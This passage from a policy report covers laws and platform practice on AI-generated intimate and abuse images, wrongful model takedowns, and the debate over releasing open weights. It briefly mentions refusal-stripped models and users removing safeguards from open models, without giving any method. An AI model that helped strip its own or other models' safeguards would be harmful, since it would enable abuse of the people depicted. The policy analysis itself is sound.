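Since May 19, 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required sites that host users' content to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. Sites must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. They apply only to images and videos, so a victim can't use them to make a model hub delete the model that produced an image.

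*Video Deepfake Abuse* quotes an Arkansas law aimed at the technology itself. Act 827, passed in April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". The law does not specify exactly what a developer of open weights must do, and courts may have to decide whether a safeguard that users can easily remove is reasonable.

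The US Constitution may also limit such laws. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that people have a right to possess AI-generated child abuse images privately at home if the images depict no real person, according to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The judge invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind the decision. While the ruling stands, an American ban on possessing the model that makes such images would probably face a similar challenge.

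In the European Union, the Digital Services Act makes a host liable for illegal material if it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Gorwa and Veale explain that a notice must be precise enough for a careful company to recognise the problem without a detailed legal investigation. A notice about an adapter that its maker advertises for child abuse images would easily meet that test, but one about a general model that can write both malware and security tests probably would not.

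Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights. The Internet Watch Foundation called on the EU to do more about AI-generated abuse images when it published its figures for the first half of 2026.

The known prosecutions mostly concern people who made images, not models. A British court jailed a man for two years and four months for making sexual AI images of children and women. London's police called the sentence disappointing, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya Londra Polisi tepki*. In early 2025, police in several countries made dozens of arrests linked to an online group that shared AI-generated abuse images. No prosecution under the new British offence for image generators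 is publicly known, so nobody can yet say whether it deters the people who make them.

### Wrongful removals and lost visibility

Hubs sometimes remove models for poor reasons. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face took down a model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, citing a loosely written software licence. They argue that relying on licences has let the company justify politically motivated removals.

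Penalties can increase wrongful deletions if a host risks a fine for leaving a file up but nothing for deleting a lawful one. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has proposed tougher duties on child abuse material, including AI-generated content, with fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue. Large fines are easier to justify for this material than for almost any other, but they also encourage hosts to delete anything doubtful.

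Something similar seems to have happened with legal pornography. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content around the time of new British restrictions, and that performers fear for material they made with full consent.

Automated searches for harmful models could also flag more harmless models than harmful ones. Suppose a hub has 3 million models, of which 15,000 are harmful. A program finds 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 14,250 harmful models and 29,850 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its results are mistakes. Staff would need to check each flagged model before deleting it. Comparing uploads with hashes of files that someone has already checked avoids most of this problem.

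Removal also makes the remaining activity harder to study. Researchers could count refusal-stripped models and trace their redistributors because both were on a public hub. If uploaders move to private chats or hidden websites, police lose information that might identify them, and developers learn less about which safeguards people are removing. Gorwa and Veale expect that authorities could drive the worst hubs off the open web and onto Tor. That would deter casual users, but it would also make public counts fall faster than actual use.

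When a hub deletes a file, it can limit the loss by keeping the file's hash, description and upload record so that approved researchers can look for copies later. It should also check whether the activity has moved elsewhere.

### The dispute over open weights

People who would restrict the release of powerful weights point out that nobody can reverse a release. If takedowns leave most determined users with the file, and one of those users could cause a disaster, the only reliable time to act is before publication. Few advocates of restriction want to ban all open models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* takes a moderate position and argues that developers can greatly reduce abuse by filtering data and testing safeguards while still releasing their models openly.

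It also rejects the argument that safeguards are pointless once one unsafe model is available. Piracy enforcement changed what casual users did, even though determined users could still find the films. This reasoning applies well to sexual deepfakes, where many offenders have little skill, but poorly to biological weapons, where the people of greatest concern would choose the unsafe model.

Defenders of open models ask how much risk a release adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question by comparing open models with existing tools, such as search engines, and taking account of existing defences. It concludes that research at the time was too limited to establish the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Open weights also let independent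 researchers study the models and make people less dependent on a handful of companies.

By this test, publishing one more refusal-stripped model adds little when thousands are already available, while leaking a model well ahead of every open one adds much more. The test has a weakness, though, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each make an attacker 10 percent more capable, every step looks small, but the attacker ends up 2.6 times as capable as at the start.

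A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever developers do, and would use the delay to prepare. For example, programmers could use closed models to repair software before attackers can use open models against it, and companies that make DNA to order could screen customers more carefully. Bengio and colleagues treat this kind of resilience as the last layer of defence, after safeguards in the model and in the products built on it.

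The delay may be short. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about two to ten months, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software. Some harms also have no good defence of this kind. Support and quick removal can help the victim of a sexual deepfake, but other people will already have seen it.

Restricting releases in one country might also achieve little. The best open model in late 2026 came from outside the United States, so if only American developers stopped publishing weights, anyone could still download that model. A restriction would delay access only if the leading open developers in other countries joined it, or if it covered a capability that none of their models yet had.
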